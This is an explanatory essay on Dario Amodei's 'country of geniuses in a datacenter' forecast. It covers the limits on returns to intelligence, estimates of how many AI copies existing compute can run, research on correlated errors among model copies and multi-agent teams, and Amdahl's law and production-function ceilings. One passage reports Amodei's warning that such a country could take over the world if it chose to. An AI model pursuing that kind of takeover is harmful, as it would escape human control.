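# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the returns to intelligence it assumes

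## The 2024 essay: what it describes, limits and predicts

The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is Dario Amodei's name for advanced AI that he expects developers to build within a few years: millions of copies of one system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most scientific fields and working many times faster than a person. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he worked in biology and neuroscience before he worked on AI. He introduced the phrase in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), which describes what such a system could do for human welfare if everything went right. He forecast that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

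The forecast depends on what Amodei calls the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more of some result, such as discoveries per year, people get by adding intelligence without changing anything else. Geniuses should considerably speed up a field that is short of ideas, but they may hardly speed up one limited by how fast cells grow. Amodei thinks most research is a mixture of the two. He lists the factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, but still predicts that biology will speed up roughly tenfold.

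### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei avoids the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he finds it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He instead writes "powerful AI", by which he means a model with six properties, probably similar in form to today's large language models. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult programs from scratch. It can use every interface available to a person working remotely, including video, mouse and keyboard control and the internet. It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Those copies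 can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with extra training for particular specialties.

The system's ability to work remotely matters more for biology than it may seem to, because Amodei is describing a virtual biologist. It would design experiments, run them through lab robots or tell human staff which ones to run, and invent new methods of measurement. He reports that people regularly misunderstand him as talking about software that analyses biologists' data. The objection that no software can rescue bad data applies only to that weaker claim, since the system he describes could collect better data.

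In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind might exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does whatever a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, with a gap something like the one between people and other animals. Amodei does not use these terms, but his description covers all three. The country is collective, the geniuses have the quality, and the speed comes from the clause about 10 to 100 times human pace.

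Amodei assumes large gains in the number and speed of minds but comparatively small gains in their quality. His geniuses outdo the best human experts, but his argument doesn't require them to surpass us as far as we surpass chimpanzees. A commenter in the thread *dario amodei machines of loving grace* on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the LessWrong forum, complained about this, asking why progress should stop near the level of top humans when AI could go much further. Amodei addresses the point in a footnote. He thinks powerful AI will probably help to build even more powerful AI, but that the extra intelligence will matter less than one might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will by then limit the pace of progress. The commenter had read the footnote and was unconvinced. Whether Amodei's answer holds depends on his account of what those factors are and how strong they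 are.

### Two extremes and five limits

Amodei takes a position between two views that he thinks are false. The first, known as the Singularity, is that superior intelligence will build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days, solving every scientific and engineering problem almost at once. Amodei objects that building hardware and running biological experiments take time. The second view is that real-world data and social factors already limit the speed of technological progress, so minds better than ours would add very little. He does not think this view is crazy, and he names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised it as a concern, though he thinks they do not fully hold it. But he says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of really smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially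 if they could act in the world as well as analyse it.

That last reply is an intuition. To get beyond it, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei suggests asking which inputs a task needs besides intelligence, and which of them runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He offers five candidates and calls the list a guess.

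The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, so an experiment on them takes a certain amount of time, however clever its designer is. Scientists also need to run many experiments in sequence, each building on the last. A major project such as developing a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Bostrom had made a related observation about speed superintelligence, that the outside world would seem to move in slow motion to a fast enough mind.

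Data may also be scarce. Particle physicists have produced a wide range of ingenious theories but have too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Another limit is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. Even an AI far more capable than today's, with enormously more computing power, could therefore predict only slightly further ahead in the general case.

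Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei assumes an AI that avoids breaking the law or hurting people, even though many things would go faster if it didn't. Such an AI has to work within the legal requirements on clinical trials, for instance. He says regulation or misplaced fear has substantially reduced the impact of some technologies that work well, citing nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

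Physical laws are the last item on the list. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made much of this argument in 2008 in a blog essay, "Thinkism". He was writing against the expectation that a superhuman AI would quickly cure ageing and disease by working out the answers. He used "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argued that nobody could learn how a cell ages just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Someone would have to do experiments, and many of them would take as long as the biological processes being studied. He too used the example of particle physics, arguing that much smarter physicists would learn nothing new without a collider. Kelly concluded that the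 speed of an AI's discoveries would often depend on how fast things happen in the world.

Amodei grants nearly all of Kelly's premises, including that experiments are necessary. The two men disagree about how much faster research can go when the people designing the experiments, and the tools for them, are much better and far more numerous.

Other readers have accepted the list but weighted its items differently. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a short reply on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok, agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, arguing that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws limit progress more than Amodei supposes. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* instead emphasizes slow experiments and the complexity of cells. He argues that researchers would have to ease both constraints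 before they could build the AI models that biology needs, so some of the work has to come before the geniuses can be of full use.

### How the limits are supposed to give way

On their own, the five limits would support a rather modest forecast. Amodei reaches a radical one by adding the claim that the other inputs hold intelligence back heavily at first, but that intelligence increasingly "routes around" them over time.

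For example, he suggests that researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn only from live animals, or build an instrument, such as a bigger particle accelerator, to collect missing data. Within ethical bounds, they might help improve the clinical trial system, help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the underlying science so that human trials become cheaper or less necessary. In this view, a constraint that is fixed over one year may be changeable over ten, though the limits never disappear completely and physical laws do not change at all.

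I think this step most needs support, because every workaround is itself a project in the physical world.

Workers have to pour the concrete for the accelerator. Researchers have to check the results of a new cell-culture method against results in animals and patients before anyone can rely on it. The same limits therefore slow the work of getting around them, and a workaround that takes eight years would help little within a ten-year forecast. Amodei writes that the key question is how fast all of it happens and in what order.

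Amodei guesses that powerful AI could help researchers discover basic biological tools, such as the gene editor CRISPR, at least ten times faster. He thinks that most other progress in biology follows from these tools, so he predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Since 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are both hundredfold accelerations, his objection is to the short time and has little to do with the rate. Experiments and new hardware take time from start to finish, and researchers must go through some minimum number of rounds to learn what nobody could have deduced. Any long chain of work therefore takes a minimum time, though Amodei thinks a massive number of projects may be able to run in parallel.

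### The predictions

Amodei calls the outcome the "compressed 21st century": in the few years after powerful AI arrives, medicine and biology make all the progress that they would otherwise have made in the whole century. His main predictions for physical health are these:

- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, although he allows that fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains in hospitals could keep the figure below 100%
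- the elimination of most cancer
- effective prevention and treatment of most inherited disease
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years

He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience and expects that medicine could cure or prevent most mental illness in the same 5 to 10 years. He also argues that artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, and that some of what researchers learn from them may apply to brains too. His example is a computational mechanism that researchers found first in AI systems and later in the brains of mice. He thinks mind uploading, the copying of a human brain into software, is almost certainly possible in principle, but he leaves it out because he thinks it is probably out of reach in that period.

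Amodei acknowledges that he has no rigorous methodology for the list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. He asks what human scientists would achieve without AI over the next 50 to 100 years, then moves the date forward. Each prediction therefore depends on two guesses, one about where human science was heading and one about how much AI can speed it up. Most of the argument about the essay concerns the second guess, but the first could also be wrong.

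Lifespan is the clearest case. In the passage that appears in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, Amodei reasons that another doubling of life expectancy would be "on trend" because it rose from about 40 to about 75 years in the 20th century. But much of that rise came from preventing premature deaths, mostly in childhood, and slowing ageing is a different problem. Amodei acknowledges the difference but still relies on the trend, arguing that any smooth trend in something complex is a sum of very different parts. If he is wrong about that, biological research could advance ten times faster and people could still die at 90. He also points out that scientists might double the lifespan within the window without knowing it yet, because they would have to wait to see how long people lived.

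Outside science, he is less confident where the limits are stronger. He is less sure that AI can bring economic growth to poor countries than that it can invent technologies, because an economy involves many human constraints and a lot of intrinsic complexity. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace and democracy, since both sides of a conflict can use it. He therefore adjusts his forecasts for different areas to account for the five limits, but it is harder to tell whether he adjusts the forecast for biology enough.

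### When the clock starts

The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI, as defined above, exists, not when the essay was published in October 2024. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. When he asks the reader to picture the whole list achieved 7 to 12 years after the essay, he assumes that powerful AI arrives in about two years and the list takes another 5 to 10. On that schedule, which he calls aggressive, the list would be completed between 2031 and 2036.

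Slow medical progress before powerful AI arrives therefore does not refute the prediction, and neither does a late arrival. An impressive new drug before then would not confirm it either. This is a reasonable way to state a conditional forecast, but it makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The definition of powerful AI has six parts, and a system could satisfy some of them years before others. For example, it might prove theorems that no prizewinner could prove but still need a person to check on it every few hours. People could then disagree for a long time about whether the forecast period had begun.

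Amodei has kept using the phrase but has changed his estimate of the date. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January 2026, turned from the benefits of powerful AI to its risks. Amodei repeated the 2024 definition and wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He now presented the country of geniuses as a threat to national security. He asked readers to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for *Fortune* in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, and wrote that such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. The *Fortune* headline credited every AI cluster with that much brainpower, which is a stronger claim than Amodei's definition, where the number of copies is only "millions".

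In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei (2026) tied the arrival to scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models become more capable as developers add computing power. He wrote that the country of geniuses is likely if this pattern continues for only another year or two. His stated confidence had grown even as the date moved later. In 2024 he gave about two years as the early end of a wide range, and by mid-2026 he considered one to two years likely. If powerful AI does arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, the window for the medical predictions will close between 2032 and 2038.

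## How many copies, how fast, and what more copies add

Amodei says his figure of millions of copies matches the projected size of training clusters by about 2027. A short calculation shows where such a number comes from and how much it depends on each copy's speed.

### From a training run to a number of copies

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, a model with P parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) does about 2P arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, 6P, because the computers also work backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6PD operations, and a cluster that finishes in t seconds does about 6PD/t operations per second.

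Afterwards the developer can run the model on the same cluster. A copy that writes r tokens per second uses 2Pr operations per second, so the number of copies N is:

N = (6PD/t) / (2Pr) = 3D/(r·t)

The size of the model cancels out when estimating how many copies the training cluster can run. A bigger model takes more compute to run, but it also needed a bigger cluster to finish training in the same time.

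For example, suppose a model trains on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each copy writes 50 tokens per second. Three times 20 trillion, divided by 50 times 8.64 million, gives about 140,000 copies, which is well short of millions.

The true figure would be lower still, because chips work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one. Each copy writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, assumes that chips running a model achieve 5% to 30% of their maximum computing speed. If chips achieved 40% in training and 10% when running the model, the figure would fall from 140,000 copies to 35,000.

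The formula also implies that N times r is fixed at 3D/t. The cluster in the illustration can write about 7 million tokens per second in total, which the developer can divide among many slow copies or a few fast ones. Amodei describes many copies that are also 10 to 100 times faster than people. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 8.4 tokens per second, so the 50 tokens per second in the illustration is about six times human speed. Running a million copies at ten times human speed would take 12 times as many tokens per second as that cluster can write, and running them at a hundred times human speed would take 120 times as many.

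In practice, making copies faster takes even more computing capacity than this. A chip is most efficient when it fetches a parameter from memory once and uses it for a large batch of copies, and making each copy faster usually means smaller batches. Reading uses chips more efficiently than writing, because a chip can process many tokens of existing text at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models reading and writing separately for this reason.

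Whether a developer should prefer faster copies or more copies depends on the work. A proof with hundreds of dependent steps benefits from one very fast copy, whereas ten thousand unrelated questions benefit from many copies. Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. If a project spends most of its time waiting for cells to grow, the developer might as well run more copies at a lower speed.

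Three features of current AI development complicate the formula. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This adds operations that 6PD leaves out. The number of copies stays the same if the developer does the extra training by running the same computers for longer, but rises if it buys more computers to finish on time. Reinforcement learning also tends to produce models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, so each copy finishes fewer tasks for the same number of tokens.

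Long contexts reduce the number of copies that can run at once. Amodei expects the copies to work alone for days or weeks, which would give each one a long record to refer back to. The chip must fetch that record from memory for every new token, and copies can share the parameters but not these records. Epoch AI points out that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, typically limits this kind of work.

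Larger clusters raise N, but by less than one might expect if developers use them to train larger models. With ten times the computers, ten times the parameters and the same data, N does not change. If a cluster grows a hundredfold and the developer splits the growth evenly between parameters and data, N grows tenfold. A company can run its model on all the computers it has, and most published estimates count all of them.

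### Estimates of how many AI workers companies could run

*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, explains why the number of copies matters. If each copy were very expensive, the world would hardly change after the first one was built. But a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would nearly double the US workforce.

Epoch AI's median estimate of what OpenAI could run in 2025 was 19 trillion tokens a day. It based this partly on hardware, about 480,000 H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip), and partly on usage, about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day. A person thinking at 380 words per minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens, so on a simple count OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a token from a model may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour,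 GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods to get an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Another common method divides the same computing power by an estimate of the brain's and gives only about 100,000 workers.

The 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 220 million per second. The table below shows how many copies that supply, and the much smaller one from the illustration, could run at different speeds. Only the OpenAI column allows for the inefficiency of running models.

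| Speed relative to human thinking | Tokens per second per copy | Copies in the illustration | Copies on OpenAI's 2025 hardware, from Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8.4 | 820,000 | 26 million |
| 6× | 50 | 140,000 | 4.4 million |
| 10× | 84 | 82,000 | 2.6 million |
| 100× | 840 | 8,200 | 260,000 |

If Epoch is roughly right, one company's hardware in 2025 could already run "millions" of copies of a model the size of GPT-5 at ten times human speed, but not at a hundred times. A system as capable as the one Amodei describes might be larger, or need more tokens for each piece of work.

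Other estimates fall in the same broad range, but they count different things. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from a personal website, gives 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in early 2026. Each worker writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 per second, about twelve times as fast as Epoch's human thinker, so the close match with Epoch's 7 million for a single company is a coincidence. Milkweed's newsletter essay *Compute as People* estimates that one H100 can do about an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2024 could have done at most 8 million hours of work per hour, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers.

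Theoncoming forecast closest to Amodei's description is AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computers to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That would take about three times the tokens that Epoch attributes to OpenAI in 2025, when OpenAI was using about 44% of its computers to run models. Running that many tokens on the smaller share would require roughly a twentyfold improvement from hardware growth and efficiency gains combined. The forecast assumes large efficiency gains and specialised chips.

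So Amodei's number of copies is plausible, at least toward the lower end of his speed range, but what a million copies can achieve is much less certain.

### What another opinion from the same model is worth

Suppose a developer puts a yes-or-no question to many copies of a model, each of which is right 70% of the time, and takes the majority answer. If the copies erred independently, the majority answer would be right 78% of the time with three copies and almost never wrong with 101.

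But copies of one model have the same parameters and training data, so their answers to the same question differ only through the randomness in how they choose each token. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this by giving each copy a score on every question. The score is the sum of a part shared by all the copies and a part specific to each one, and a copy errs when its score falls below a threshold.

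Suppose half of the variance in the scores is common to all copies. For each copy to be wrong 30% of the time, the threshold must be 0.52 standard deviations below the average score. With enough copies, the variation specific to each one cancels out, so the majority is wrong whenever the common part alone falls below the threshold. The common part has a standard deviation of 0.71 (the square root of one half), so the threshold is 0.74 of those smaller standard deviations below the average. If the common part is normally distributed, it falls that low 23% of the time. The majority of a million copies would therefore be right 77% of the time, compared with 70% for one copy.

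Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, express the same problem as an effective team size. If ρ is the correlation between the answers of any two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks), then N agents provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. That number can never exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.2, a million copies provide only about as much information as five independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how correlation affects a vote. If each copy is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.2, the share of copies that answer correctly varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and adding copies does not reduce it below that.

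Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

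Someone who can check answers can make use of that 98.4%, even though a vote cannot. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven independent attempts at a seven-step problem. Only one produced the correct number, though between them the attempts covered most of the solution. A majority vote could not have picked out the correct attempt, but a reliable test of the answer would have found it at once. Extra copies are therefore worth much more where answers are easy to check. Answers in mathematics and programming often are, but checking one in biology may take another experiment.

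### Experiments with more attempts and more agents

Even with a perfect checker, repeated attempts bring diminishing gains. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and the share solved at least once rose to 35% with two runs, 39% with four, 43% with eight, 45% with sixteen and 46% with all thirty-two. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Epoch guessed that further runs would never bring the total above 50%.

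A better model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached the same level in one run. It solved about half of the same problems, judging by the scores in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, although a Pro run uses more computing power than an ordinary one. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, ten runs of plain GPT-5.4 together solved 38%, the same as one run of GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, claims 98% on that tier for the company's new model, on a problem set that Epoch had corrected since the GPT-5.4 runs. For these problems, improving the model raised scores more than running extra copies of the old one could. This partly supports the complaint that Amodei puts too little weight on intelligence beyond the level of top humans.

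How much extra copies help also depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute. Separate parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions about medicine and expert knowledge, and least on tasks such as software engineering, where each action changes the files or machines the model works with next. Most laboratory research looks more like software engineering in this respect.

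Amodei's copies would also talk to one another, and several groups have studied what that adds. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 agents on difficult multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems. The agents answered alone, then revised their answers twice. When revising, some saw their teammates' answers, some only their own earlier answer, and some irrelevant answers to other questions. On the arithmetic problems, 30 agents without contact had an effective team size of about six, measured by the variety of their answers. When agents saw their teammates' answers, they converged, and the effective size fell to 1.8. Accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% after revision, but agents that saw their teammates' answers did no better than those that reconsidered alone, so the improvement seems to have come from reconsidering.

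On multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents agreed so much that they were worth about 1.2 independent agents. Some of this agreement is harmless, since agents that all have the right answer also agree. Most of the models were small by current standards, but copies of the larger model in the same family agreed with each other even more.

Debate and voting are a narrow test of what more copies add, because teams normally divide up the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six practical tasks, across 260 configurations. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. On financial analysis, where agents could search different sources at the same time, a team with a central coordinator raised the average score from 35% to 63%. On a crafting game based on Minecraft, where each step depends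 on the last, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, and a team without any coordination scored 17% compared with the single agent's 57%. The single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item, while the teams split this into artificial subtasks and used much of their budget on messages.

The equal budget makes this a harsh test of Amodei's idea, since his country would add computers along with copies. But it does isolate the losses from coordination, and it shows that they can exceed the benefit of more agents when a task doesn't divide well. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. A team of geniuses might likewise do worse than a single genius on easy work, but the projects Amodei has in mind are presumably hard even for them.

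Smaller studies often find that the best team size is in single digits. *OSC* (2025) tried 2 to 10 collaborating agents and got the best results with 6, while communication kept growing as agents were added. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) lists several experiments in which performance peaked at three to five agents, and one system in which it kept rising with more than a thousand, though only logarithmically. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that serve users, the burden of proof is on whoever proposes a team. None of these experiments approaches a million agents or several years of research, so they can't settle what a country of them would do, but they make it unsafe to assume that output grows in proportion to the number of agents.

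### Where the comparison with a country fails

In some ways a country of copies would have large advantages over a country of people. Each human scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a developer can train a model once and then copy it. If one copy's work improves the model, every copy can have the improvement at once. Epoch AI notes that millions of digital workers who learned on the job and shared the results could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Copies also don't tire, so one can work all 168 hours of the week, a little over four times a normal working week, before counting its greater speed.

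But a country also has millions of bodies, whereas the copies would have to compete with one another for robots and technicians. People also have separate experience. Two biologists who spent their careers on different organisms have seen different things go wrong, and probably never published most of it. Copies start with identical memories and diverge only as they do different work.

A country's institutions also check one another. A laboratory that publishes a false result usually has rivals eager to refute it, and a regulator has different interests from the company whose drug it reviews. If one model fills all of these roles, the reviewer may well share the flaw that caused the original error. In the comparison of 71 models, Kim and colleagues also had some models judge others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever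 they would have given it too. Human scientists share textbooks and fashions, so their errors aren't independent either. A datacenter could run models from several companies, but that would help less if the best models' mistakes continue to become more alike.

The copies need not stay identical, though, since developers could give them the specialist training that Amodei mentions. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that differences between agents help in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. With identical agents, results stopped improving at about four agents. Two agents that used different models and had different instructions (one might play a mathematician and the other a careful logician) did slightly better than sixteen identical ones, scoring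 67.7% against 65.3% when the agents voted on answers.

Most of that benefit seems to depend on having different models. When Yang and colleagues gave agents different roles but the same model, the best voting score rose only from 65.5% to 66.0%. Different models with the same instructions reached 71.5%, and a mixture of models and roles reached 76.9%. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing model families raised the limit on effective team size, from about 1.2 to 1.9 on one set of questions. Both studies relied mainly on small models, and neither tested copies with extra training in different specialties. Such training would change the parameters, so it might well do more than changing the instructions.

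Giving copies different evidence is probably the stronger reply. In the FrontierMath experiments, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run, while the 32 runs of GPT-5 contributed only one. Epoch AI attributes the difference to web search, which only ChatGPT Agent had. In biology, a copy that runs a new experiment gets an observation that was not in anyone's training data, and that observation can be useful even if the copy reasons exactly like the others.

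Copies that divide up the work don't need independent opinions. A thousand identical copies can each study a different protein, and a shared blind spot may spoil some of the results without making the rest redundant. A million copies are therefore most useful when a problem splits into many separate parts, each with its own data and a reliable way to check the answer. In biology, each part usually needs its own experiment, so the number of copies that can work this way depends on laboratory capacity.

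## Returns to intelligence when other inputs are fixed

If the world's biology laboratories kept the same benches, animals and technicians while the intelligence available to direct them grew a thousandfold, biology would surely advance faster. How much faster depends on how far extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. In Amodei's example of an air force with pilots but no planes, no substitution is possible, so adding pilots doesn't help. Formulas from economics and computer engineering cover both this case and those where substitution is partly possible, and they show the maximum gain in each.

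### Marginal and total returns

If an air force has 100 planes and 60 pilots, and each plane needs one pilot, a 61st pilot puts another plane in the air. Once it has 100 pilots, another adds nothing, so the marginal return to pilots, meaning the gain from one more, is zero. The total return is still very large, because no plane would fly without pilots.

Amodei writes that the returns to intelligence are high for biology's most important discoveries, but in his footnote about AI that helps to build better AI, he appeals to "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". The two claims are compatible if progress rises steeply as intelligence grows from today's level and flattens out later. Human biologists would then be on the steep part of the curve and the country of geniuses on the flat part, where even smarter systems would add little.

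Amodei's prediction of a compressed 21st century requires added intelligence to keep speeding up biology until it progresses about ten times faster than it does now. If the speedup levelled off at three times, the prediction would be wrong even though he would be right about decreasing returns.

### Amdahl's law

For a single project, the simplest way to find the ceiling is the formula behind Amdahl's law, which computer engineers have used since the 1960s to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Let s be the share of a project's time that nobody can shorten, and let a be the factor by which everything else speeds up. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes s plus (1 − s)/a. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

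S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

A ten-year project that includes one year of unavoidable waiting has s = 10%. If the other nine years of work go a hundred times faster, they take about a month. The whole project then takes 1.09 years, which is only about nine times faster.

| Share of time nobody can shorten | Speed-up if the rest goes 10× faster | Speed-up if the rest goes 100× faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
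|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3 | 3.3 |

Amodei gives a range of 10 to 100 times human speed. At 10 times, a project can finish in a tenth of the original time only if every part of it can be sped up. At 100 times, the parts that can't be sped up must take less than about 9% of the original time.

The formula also shows why Amodei emphasizes workarounds so heavily. Once thinking is fast, nearly all the remaining gains come from shortening the other parts of a project. In the ten-year project, replacing hundredfold thinking speed with infinite speed raises the overall speedup only from about 9-fold to 10-fold. Halving the year of waiting instead raises it to about 17-fold.

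Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but a field with enough laboratories could still complete far more projects each year by running them side by side, even if none finished any sooner.

### Intelligence and experiments as two inputs

For the output of a whole field, economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs they use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. If an air force can only use one pilot per plane, σ is zero. But a real air force with spare pilots could also fly its planes at night. Similarly, a laboratory with extra intelligence could replace some experiments by designing the others more carefully and getting more out of their results.

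The standard formula for this is the constant-elasticity production function. Let I be the amount of intelligence and E the number of experiments, both measured so that today's level is 1. With equal weight on each, output Y is

Y = (½I^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Today's output is then also 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as I grows with E fixed at 1, I^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2. At 0.8, ρ is −¼ and the ceiling is 2⁴, or 16. At exactly 1, the formula becomes √(I × E), which has no ceiling.

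| Increase in intelligence, experiments fixed | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.8 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100× | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000× | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | unlimited |

Intelligence here means useful thinking, which may grow much more slowly than the number of copies if the copies make the same mistakes.

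Amodei's two claims fit an elasticity of 0.8 quite well. The first thousandfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by about eight, and further increases can at most double it again. Even so, a tenfold gain in output would take about 4,000 times today's intelligence. If the elasticity is below about 0.77, no amount of intelligence produces a tenfold gain while experiments stay fixed.

The equal weights are an assumption too. Suppose intelligence has weight w and experiments have weight 1 − w. At an elasticity of 0.5, with experiments fixed, the formula becomes

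Y = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/I)

This is Amdahl's law again, with the weight on experiments in place of s. Intelligence would need a weight of 90% for the ceiling on the speedup to reach tenfold. A field in which most of the work is thinking can therefore speed up a great deal even at a low elasticity.

In the same formula, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, an extra experiment adds nearly four times as much to output when intelligence is a hundred times more abundant. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes a similar shift from the point of view of Los Alamos National Laboratory. He expects that when machine reasoning is abundant, the scarce resources will be the selection of worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, the validation of claims and the authority of accountable institutions. He considers the objection that capable AI would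 make selection and validation easy as well, since both involve reasoning, and replies that a model cannot use a measurement that nobody has made.

That reply is correct, but better design can get more evidence from the same number of experiments. If each experiment became three times as informative, the effect would be the same as tripling E, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 6. Amodei expects some of this, since he thinks AI may learn more from a first round of experiments and so narrow down the second. DeBardeleben sees a danger in relying on it, because projects can each look sensible when a system ranks them one at a time, even if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. He recommends reserving some laboratory capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest.

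### What the estimates of elasticity measure

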